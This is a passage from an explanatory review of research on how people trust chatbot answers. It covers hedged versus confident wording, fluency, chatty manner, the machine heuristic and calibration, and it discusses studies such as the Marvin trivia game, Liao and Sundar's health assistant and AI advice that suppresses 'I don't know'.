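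People also reacted to the phrases far more strongly than the models' accuracy justified. When Zhou and colleagues prompted the models to express certainty on exam questions, 53% of the answers with boosters were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but that gap was only 21 points, while the gap in people's reliance on Marvin was about 80. The comparison is rough because the exam questions were not the ones in the game.

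The models and the participants' responses date from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. People who have since caught chatbots making confident mistakes may now be warier of plain statements.

### Five confident mistakes

In the other versions of the game, participants saw Marvin's full answers and found out after each of 50 questions how they had done. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up. If an answer has a probability *q* of being correct, the expected score for relying on it is

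*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1,

which is positive only when *q* is above one half. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would end with zero, and so would one who always looked things up. To do better, players had to use the wording.

Each version had 25 new participants. In the calibrated version, every correct answer had a booster and every wrong answer had a hedge. At first, people relied on 94% of the answers with boosters and 7% of those with hedges, and after about 20 rounds they were nearly perfect. Overall, 97% of their decisions were right. So people can use hedges and boosters very well if they get feedback and the phrases match the answers' accuracy.

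In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but came with boosters, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" (the capital is Port Vila). People relied on these wrong answers 73% of the time. The remaining 30 answers were perfectly calibrated, but people's decisions in those rounds were right only 86% of the time.

In the underconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were correct but hedged. People got 66% of their decisions right in the early rounds, compared with 76% in the overconfident version. But they recovered completely, reaching 98% in the last 30 rounds, while the confident mistakes in the overconfident version did lasting harm.

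In the last 30 rounds every booster was right and every hedge was wrong, so players could make a mistake only by looking up an answer with a booster or relying on one with a hedge. Zhou and colleagues found that people in the overconfident version relied on hedged answers more than the comparison group (9% against 3%), as if they had stopped believing any of Marvin's phrases. But that difference is too small to account for most of the errors. The rest probably came from people looking up correct answers because they no longer believed Marvin's boosters. If so, the main lasting harm was lost trust rather than overreliance, as with the confident witness who made a mistake.

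That depended on the score appearing after every question. Without it, players couldn't have learned that Luganville was wrong, and the boosters would presumably have kept working. The groups were also small, "lasting" means 30 more questions in the same sitting, and participants' pay didn't depend on their points. To exclude spammers, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which may have removed some honest people who paid no attention to the wording.

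### The same phrase from a different chatbot

How people interpret a hedge depends on how the speaker usually talks. In a follow-up study, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people answered geography questions with two agents. Both agents used the same moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but one otherwise used phrases that express certainty and the other used hedges.

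People relied on moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually hedged. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20 points. An agent that is normally certain sounds doubtful when it says "pretty sure", whereas a normally hesitant one sounds confident. A developer could therefore match every phrase to the right probability, and users could still misread it because they were used to a different mix of phrases.

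Participants also rated the hesitant agent less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 against 3.35 for the confident agent, and only 40% were willing to work with it again, against 74%. They never saw either agent's answers, so they had no evidence that the hesitant agent's were worse. This is the confidence heuristic applied to a machine. Such ratings give companies a commercial reason to avoid hedges. Preference training also discourages hedges, since raters, as Zhou and colleagues found, tend to mark hedged answers down.

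### The same hedge in another language

How people use hedges also depends on their language. Japanese speakers routinely use hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", whereas German and Mandarin speakers tend to use more boosters. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) examined whether these differences affect how people respond to an AI.

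The researchers recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person played a version of the trivia game with 30 questions in each language, again seeing only the opening of each answer. Because everyone played in both languages, the difference between languages couldn't be explained by some people being more trusting than others.

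In French and German, people treated hedges and moderate phrases much as they did in English. In Japanese, they relied more on every kind of marked phrase, including hedges. They relied on boosters 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

People may rely more on Japanese hedges because they discount them as politeness. This could also explain the results for boosters, since a firm claim stands out more in a language where people usually soften what they say. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the phrases. Advanced speakers of each language rated how certain its phrases sounded, and they agreed only moderately. The usual Japanese equivalent of "I think it's X" counted as weak, while "I believe it is X" counted as moderate in English.

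The models hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of the phrases in GPT-4o's answers were weak ones, but this didn't seem to protect Japanese users. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying how often people relied on boosters by how often answers with boosters were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.66 × 11.3% ≈ 7.5% in English and 0.79 × 14.9% ≈ 11.7% in Japanese, so the risk was more than 50% higher in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

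These numbers combine error rates on exam questions with people's behaviour in a geography quiz, and they rest on the assumption that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. This assumption is reasonable when the answer is hidden, but too pessimistic when readers can see it and know something about the subject. The ranking of the languages is more believable than the percentages. A company that tuned its chatbot's hedges on English speakers would still have good reason to test them again in Japanese.

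Rathi and colleagues also report that people relied on plain statements even more than on boosters. So the 25 people who first played the Marvin game were not the only ones who readily relied on answers with no mention of certainty.

### A confident tone makes people report fewer errors

The trivia games hid the answer or were about facts people didn't know, so participants had little chance of finding a mistake by thinking. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 online workers a case they could examine. Each person saw one picture of a social situation, an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning.

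Some of the explanations were sound. The researchers had altered the others to leave out an important step, contradict themselves or mention something that wasn't there. They also changed the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions, "likely" and "suggests" in neutral ones, and "definitely" and "without doubt" in confident ones.

Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The results by tone were as follows.

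| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. Confidence reduced their scrutiny, as it did for the people who didn't want to buy data on a confident adviser.

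People reported an error in 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of about 58%. The rates in the table are all lower than that, so they seem to include the sound explanations, where 16% of people also reported an error. A confident tone may therefore have made people less inclined to report any error, real or imagined, without making them much worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Even so, Park and colleagues found the effect of tone largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest errors to notice.

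Tone could still affect trust, even though average trust was about the same across the three tones. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error gave the system 3.12 for trust, close to the 3.23 it got for sound reasoning, while those who noticed the error gave it 1.99. Missing an error was associated with about 1.1 extra points of trust. Confident wording lowered the share who reported an error by about ten percentage points compared with hedged wording, so by leading more people to miss errors it would raise average trust by only about 0.1 points. The experiment, with 800 people split over three tones, was too small to detect that reliably. Measuring trust alone would not have shown the change in what people noticed.

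Moral judgements also differ from facts such as dates because they have no agreed answer. People's trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (*r* = 0.82). Even the neutral versions contained words like "likely", so nobody in this experiment read purely plain statements.

### Confidence without support

People don't always favor an assertive chatbot, even when they haven't caught it in a mistake. Witten's *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (2025) describes an experiment by three master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark. They asked 24 people to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about music, health, geography and physics with help from a chatbot based on ChatGPT. The chatbot sounded either confident or uncertain, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants could also look at Google's top search result.

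When the chatbot sounded confident, participants rated it as more competent and more often chose it as their main source. But some became suspicious when it sounded very sure and gave no support for its claims. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one said. Others found it more honest when it admitted doubt. Many used Google to check the chatbot, and often trusted Google more even when both gave the same answer.

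The experiment had only 24 participants, so it can show that these reactions exist but not how common they are. Participants didn't check Google significantly less often when the chatbot sounded confident, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real difference, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the larger studies. The participants' comments suggest a further experiment, in which people would read the same confident answer with and without a reason for it. If people lose trust because the confidence is unsupported, they should trust boosters more when a reason is attached, and they might not be suspicious of a plain statement at all, since it makes no claim about its own certainty.

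## Fluent prose, a chatty manner and the idea that machines are objective

Speakers use hedges and boosters to show how sure they are. Readers also respond to authority cues that don't express certainty, such as prose that is easy to read, an assistant that greets them and remembers what they said earlier, or the knowledge that a computer produced the answer. Each cue has its own explanation, and these explanations lead to different predictions about when people will believe a wrong answer.

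### How easy reading comes to feel like truth

Processing fluency, or how easy a sentence is to read, can affect belief because people notice the ease but not its cause. A sentence is often easy to read because the reader has seen the claim before or because it fits with what the reader already knows. Such claims are true more often than not, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. But short words, good grammar and clear print also make a sentence easy to read, whether or not it is true.

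Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999 with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". They printed the statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background and asked people whether each one was true. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. The colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so people must have believed some statements partly because they were easy to read. The effect was small, and it appeared with obscure facts, which people had little other basis for judging.

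Repetition also makes a sentence easier to process, and Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repeating false statements made them seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. One of the false statements was that the pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari.

However, people can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. In experiments that Unkelbach published in 2007, some participants first went through training in which the easily processed statements were mostly false. Afterwards they were more likely to call such statements false. This suggests that people trust fluent prose because, in their experience, it has tended to be accurate.

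### Fluent errors about The Lord of the Rings

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports a 2026 experiment on whether polished language can make up for mistakes. Participants judged conversations with a chatbot about The Lord of the Rings. The chatbot was either fluent or curt and clumsy, and its answers were either correct or contained errors. All the participants had passed a quiz on the subject, so they should have been able to catch the errors. They rated the fluent chatbot that gave wrong answers as highly as the curt one that gave right answers.

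A little algebra shows how much fluency would have to be worth. Let *m* be the rating of the curt, correct chatbot. If fluency adds *f* points and errors take away *e* points, the fluent chatbot with errors scores

*m* + *f* − *e*,

which equals *m* only when *f* = *e*. Fluent language was therefore worth about as much to these readers as correct facts. (The ratings would also match if neither fluency nor errors made any difference, but the university attributes the result to the fluent language.)

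Readers may have noticed the errors and still given equal ratings. A fan may see that the chatbot has put a battle in the wrong place and still find it a knowledgeable companion overall. Gulati and Oliver would call this a halo effect, where one good quality leads people to assume others. The effect is less dangerous for readers who know the subject, since they at least won't repeat the errors they notice.

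Curtness is also not quite the opposite of processing fluency, since an answer like "It's Nouakchott" is curt but very easy to read. People may have rated the curt chatbot lower because it seemed unhelpful or unfriendly, in which case the experiment partly tested the effect of manner.

An experiment on medical answers produced a similar pattern. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that participants couldn't tell a doctor's answers from AI-generated ones, but preferred the AI's. They rated its accurate answers best, and its less accurate ones about the same as the doctor's. Since they couldn't tell which answers came from a machine, beliefs about machines can't easily explain the preference. Something in the text must have appealed to them, perhaps thoroughness or sympathy as well as fluency.

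Fluency doesn't fully explain this trust, though. Huschens and colleagues found that readers considered ChatGPT's texts clearer than Wikipedia's but no more trustworthy. In a study by Anderl and colleagues, participants rated chatbot answers as more credible than encyclopedia pages, though not easier to understand.

### A chatty assistant that gives false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chattier assistant makes people more willing to trust misinformation. (Sundar also worked on the interviews about trust in ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia.) They preregistered an online experiment with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one of a set of sample questions and received a reply containing false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according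 to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the chatty assistant used greetings and small talk, recalled details from earlier in the conversation and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other version did none of this. The participants were US adults aged 18 to 77, and each false claim stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

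People trusted the chatty version more and found its information more credible, although the information was false in both versions. The chatty wording didn't express more certainty, so this effect is separate from that of boosters.

The design can't show which part of the chatty manner was responsible. Greussing and colleagues had already found that text seems more credible when it appears gradually, even when the source is a scientist, so the typing may have contributed. The assistant also never gave correct advice, so it is unknown whether its manner would raise the credibility of true claims just as much. If it did, people would become more trusting but no worse at telling true from false.

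Gulati and Oliver observe that many companies seem reluctant to give their chatbots faces. They suggest this is because people can feel judged by a face, whereas a text box makes them less self-conscious and more willing to confide and accept guidance. This is speculation about companies' motives, but it is a reason not to assume that every humanlike feature increases trust.

### Only people who checked became more skeptical

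Liao and Sundar also varied what people could do about the false information. Sundar's theory of how people respond to AI distinguishes between seeing a feature, which can prompt a quick assumption, and using it, which can change what a person knows. The experiment therefore had four conditions:

- no way to verify the information
- a cue that people could see but not act on
- a button that they had to press before continuing
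- a button that they could press or ignore

The two news accounts differ about the cue. McVerry, writing for Penn State, describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes a "verify this information" button that didn't work. The difference matters because a warning gives people a reason to doubt the information, but the button only suggests that someone could check it.

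The cue made almost no difference to trust. But with about 120 people in each condition, a difference smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation would usually not have been statistically significant, so the cue may have had a small effect.

People who pressed the button to check the information found it less credible, and their trust in the assistant fell too. This isn't very surprising, because the information was always false and the check told them whether evidence supported it. The more useful finding is that just having a checking feature available protected people so little.

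When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people did it. If checking lowers credibility by *d* points for each person who does it, the optional button lowers the average by only about *d*/2, because half the people didn't press it. Those who did may also have been the ones who were already suspicious and needed it least. The compulsory button avoids both problems because everyone in that condition had to check.

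Half may be an optimistic estimate for everyday use, because these participants believed they were testing a new product and so had a good reason to try its buttons. Someone who wants to know whether ginger helps with nausea has less reason to check.

The experiment also can't show that checking helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. None of the advice was correct, so a feature that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful.

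### Chatbots with different personalities

Friendliness, enthusiasm and attention to detail can all make a chatbot seem more human, but they don't have the same effect on credibility. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, compared their effects using the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. They asked GPT-4 for five landmarks in Iceland, a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. They had it rewrite each answer the way someone high or low in one trait would write it, keeping the facts the same.

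The 190 participants each saw screenshots of three exchanges, supposedly with three different chatbots. One answer showed a high level of a trait, one showed a low level, and one was the original. They rated the information from 1 to 7 on qualities such as accuracy, believability and completeness. The table gives the average ratings for the high and low versions and the effect size *r*, where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.5 large.

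| Trait | High | Low | Effect size (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | 0.87 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | 0.40 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | 0.15 |

Conscientiousness had by far the largest effect. The test statistic was zero, meaning nobody in that group rated the careless chatbot above the careful one. The careful chatbot was the most credible and sounded the most like a reference work. It gave exact measurements and timings and left out emotional remarks, while the careless one told readers to chop "a few cloves" of garlic and boil the spaghetti until it was no longer crunchy.

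Some of this preference is reasonable. GPT-4 was supposed to keep the facts the same, but the careful version added useful information, such as alternative ingredients and a reminder to book tours in advance, so it is right to rate that version as more complete. Its answers were also longer, but length by itself did not predict credibility.

The researchers expected an extraverted chatbot to be more credible, but it was less credible. This seems to contradict the experiment with the health assistant, where chattiness increased trust. But that assistant talked to the participants and remembered what they had said, while Byeon and colleagues' participants read somebody else's conversation, where enthusiasm about spaghetti may have seemed pointless. The evidence on extraversion is also fairly weak. The comparison of high and low versions gave *p* = 0.031, which would not be significant after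 a strict correction for testing five traits, and a second analysis based on how extraverted each chatbot seemed to participants gave *p* = 0.06.

In that second analysis, conscientiousness was again the strongest predictor. But the personality questionnaire asks whether the chatbot seems dependable, and the credibility scale asks whether its information is trustworthy. These are nearly the same question, so we can learn little about causes from a strong correlation between the answers.

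Changing the personality also changed how confident the answers sounded. Conscientious answers often opened with "Certainly" or "Absolutely". Neurotic ones contained worries about each step of the recipe and questions such as "right?" and "okay?", which work like hedges. The ratings for these traits therefore reflect both the manner of the answers and how certain they sounded.

Byeon and colleagues advise designers who want credible chatbots to avoid wording that suggests uncertainty. Following this advice would also make wrong answers more convincing, so credibility is a poor goal on its own. The researchers do warn that people could use their findings to make unreliable information more believable.

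Other studies differ on whether a pleasant manner makes errors harder to catch. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that warmth made people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that those with a polite chatbot were less susceptible to its false answers. A chatbot can be polite without being warm, and a little distance may help people stay critical.

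### Two beliefs about machines

The machine heuristic is Sundar's name for the mental shortcut of judging information by assumptions about what machines are like. In its positive form, people assume that machines are objective and accurate. In its negative form, they assume that machines can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The same person can hold both beliefs, trusting a computer to add up a bill but not to write a letter of condolence.

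In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported behaviour that fits the positive form. In several experiments, people relied more on the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. One task, guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, has a definite answer and calls for little sympathy.

Liao and Sundar explain trust in a chatty assistant through the negative belief about machines rather than the positive one. On their account, small talk and a memory for details make the assistant seem less mechanical, which weakens people's usual objection to taking advice from a machine and raises their trust. Век adds that chattiness did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective.

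That objection was always a poor reason for doubt, because whether ginger works better than chemotherapy doesn't depend on whether the speaker can detect emotions. Still, people may see health advice as partly a matter of judgement, since a good doctor considers the patient as well as the disease.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that chattiness increases trust. In an earlier conference abstract about the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar attributed the effect to social presence. The two explanations are compatible, because an assistant that feels like an intelligent being is unlikely to seem mechanical. But the researchers assigned the chatty manner at random and only measured the beliefs, so the data can't show which belief raised trust. The mediation analysis by Anderl and colleagues has the same limitation. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt,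 2025) found that people's trust in a chatbot correlated with how intelligent and lively it seemed, but a correlation can't show which belief was the cause either.

### Algorithm aversion

Some well-known experiments suggest that people trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants chose whether to base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

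The positive machine heuristic may partly cause algorithm aversion. Someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect will be more disappointed by a mistake than someone who expected a few. That would explain why people favour algorithms in experiments that give them no feedback but abandon them in experiments that do. Similarly, the confident witnesses lost more credibility over an error than the hesitant ones.

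Gulati and Oliver describe the opposite tendency, automation bias, in which operators defer to a machine even when other information contradicts it. The two can coexist, because aversion begins only after a person recognises an error. A pilot who trusts an instrument over the view from the window hasn't yet accepted that the instrument is wrong.

Chatbot users often don't notice errors, which may be why algorithm aversion does so little to protect them. When they do notice one, their trust falls, as it did for people who pressed Liao and Sundar's button and for players who caught Marvin making confident mistakes. But neither experiment included a human who made the same mistakes, so neither shows that people lose more trust in a chatbot than they would in a person.

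Conversation might also soften users' reaction to errors. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes. A chatbot that apologises and offers a new answer seems to learn from its mistake. If the apology convinces users, they may forgive errors that would have made them give up on a statistical model.

### Where the explanations disagree

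Fluent prose, a conversational manner and the belief that machines are objective can each make a chatbot's answer more credible. These explanations predict different results in experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Change | If fluency matters | If manner matters | If people think machines are objective | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same text as a chat instead of a page | No difference | More credible | More credible | Errors more credible (Anderl and colleagues; Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero) |
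| Make a chatbot's language clumsier | Less credible | No difference | No difference | Less credible (Radboud University) |
| Make a chatbot chattier | No difference | More credible | No difference, or less credible | More credible (Liao and Sundar) |
| Attribute the text to a person instead of a machine | No difference | No difference | Less credible | More credible (Greussing and colleagues) |

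Fluency and a chatty manner each explain a result that the other explanations don't predict. The belief that machines are objective explains no such result, and the last row of the table contradicts it. The forum posts in the Polish experiment also count against it, because they seemed to come from a person.

PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 US adults trusted health advice more when it came from a human nurse than from an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Trust in the two AI sources didn't differ significantly. People also rated intuitive advice as more credible than counterintuitive advice, with averages of 3.46 and 3.12, and the gap was larger when the medical stakes were higher. People may therefore trust a wrong answer that matches what they already believe, even if its style does little to persuade them.

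*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which talking with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas. It made no difference whether they thought they were talking to a machine or a person. The arguments seem to have persuaded people without help from a machine's reputation for objectivity, although changing someone's mind in a debate is different from giving them a fact they asked for.

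These results don't rule out the positive machine heuristic, because its effect may depend on which human the machine is compared with. Greussing and colleagues compared their chatbot with a professor, and the health experiment compared AI with a nurse. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms when the alternative was ordinary people guessing a stranger's weight. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight, the alternative is rarely a dermatologist and more likely a friend's opinion or a forum. A machine may well seem objective compared with those.

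## How far readers overestimate chatbot answers, and when trusting them is reasonable

Readers can trust a chatbot's answers too much on average (poor calibration) or fail to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (poor discernment). Researchers measure both by asking people how likely each answer is to be correct and comparing these estimates with whether the answers are actually correct.

### Measuring calibration and discernment

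The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each band, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*conf*ₖ − *acc*ₖ|,

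where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in band *k*, *N* is the total number of answers, and *conf*ₖ and *acc*ₖ are the band's average confidence and accuracy. Zero is perfect.

A common measure of discernment is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

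Suppose a reader sees ten answers, six of them right, and gives each one a 90% chance of being right. All ten fall in one band, so the expected calibration error is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.30. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and all are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 12/24 = 0.5.

If the reader gives every answer 60% instead, the calibration error falls to zero, but the AUC is still 0.5.

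A second reader gives 95% confidence to five correct answers and one incorrect one, and 85% to one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are about 0.12 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.60 ≈ 0.31, slightly worse than the first reader's. But of the 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the reader gives the correct answer more confidence in 15 and equal confidence in 8, so the AUC is (15 + 4)/24 ≈ 0.79. If this reader looked up only the four answers rated 85%, they would find three of the four errors.

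### Readers compared with the model's own confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to compare readers with the models whose answers they read. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the US, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They never saw the model confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer.

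The researchers measured the models' confidence in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and scaled them to add up to one. For trivia questions with short answers, they showed a small version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

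In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, which were mostly plain statements. A typical one began "The answer is [A] Velocity" and then gave reasons.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

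On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration error was about two to two and a half times the model's, mainly because readers overestimated how accurate the answers were. On the trivia questions, the two errors were nearly the same size, although the model tended to be underconfident and the readers overconfident.

For all three models, readers' confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right than the model's own confidence. An AUC of 0.59 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, readers were more confident in the right one only about three times in five. The models' own confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four. So the models' confidence contained information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers.

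Knowing the subject didn't seem to help much. People who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.60 with GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.58 for the others, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also picked an answer, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

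The calibration figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, which gave them a larger share of hard questions. The small version of GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. A reader who is 80% confident in every answer would look badly overconfident on the first set and slightly underconfident on the second.

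All three models are also now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, which should reduce readers' overestimates. Fewer mistakes wouldn't directly change the AUC, because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each, but it could change if newer models' mistakes are harder or easier to spot. In a more recent experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people again had more confidence in a model's correct responses than in its incorrect ones, so readers can still tell them apart to some extent.

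### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses had about nine words and gave no reason, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People had more confidence in short explanations than in the nine-word responses, and more again in long ones. The first difference could be sensible, because a response with a reason gives the reader something to judge. The second is more worrying. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses. (The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to discernment as if it did.)

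Both scores are lower than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the model was right. A participant might read "I am sure" before a wrong answer and "I am not sure" before a right one, so the wording misled people about as often as it helped them.

Explanations can sometimes help, though. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who had no idea how to solve a problem did much better with a summary of the model's reasoning than with the solution alone. The people most likely to accept a wrong answer were somewhat familiar with the problem, doubted they could solve it, and saw a brief account of where the answer came from. An explanation's effect therefore seems to depend on its content and the reader's prior knowledge, as well as its length.

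Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model confidence. They reused the ratings from their second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when model confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, matched | AUC, ordinary | AUC, matched |
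|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o (small) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Both gaps narrowed for every model, and the gap in readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones shrank by roughly a third to three-fifths. These results look slightly better than they should because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. With GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations. A third experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

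This discernment did not help people answer more accurately, however. When the wording matched, they could tell more easily that a multiple-choice answer was doubtful, but they didn't know which answer was right.

### Wrong answers about films

A reader who doesn't know the answer to a question can also decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined how AI advice affects that decision. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

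The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model was likely to get them wrong. Some participants could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, but never saw its name. In the first experiment, the model answered live. In the others, participants saw one of three answers that the researchers had saved from the first experiment. The table covers the groups who had no money at stake.

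| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request, saved | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request, saved | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | On request, saved | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Automatically, saved | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

When advice was available, people almost never declined to answer. They answered more questions but got about a third as many right (9.2%, against 27.5% without advice, over the last three experiments). The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as supplying answers to questions they would otherwise have skipped.

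Only the second experiment measured confidence. Without AI, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28% of the questions right, so they had a good sense of how little they knew. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and people got 10% right. If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2 points to 66. The expected calibration error can't be smaller than this gap, so it was at least 0.66 with AI.

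A 9% success rate is about what someone would get by copying the 18 saved answers. One of them called the turtle in *Momo* green, which the researchers accepted as correct. Another described the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham* as white with blue trim, and the researchers also accepted "white". Copying every answer would have scored roughly 6% to 11%, depending on whether the second one counts as correct.

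The confident tone of the advice may not explain the effect, because the researchers never varied it. Nearly all the saved answers were plain statements with specific details, such as the claim that Asenath in *Joseph: King of Dreams* has a female capuchin monkey as a pet, when she actually has a cat. A hedged answer such as "possibly a monkey" might have had much the same effect, because it would still have given people something to write down. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond, but they acknowledge that people may simply have trusted the AI or felt less reluctant to answer once they had a suggestion. The effect may also not be specific to AI, since no group in the experiments got the same advice from a person or a search engine.

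In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. These incentives made them more careful. In the second experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the incentives, and got 17% right instead of 10%. But they still declined only 2% of the time. On these averages, someone with access to the AI would lose about 38 cents over six questions and someone without it about 7 cents, while someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

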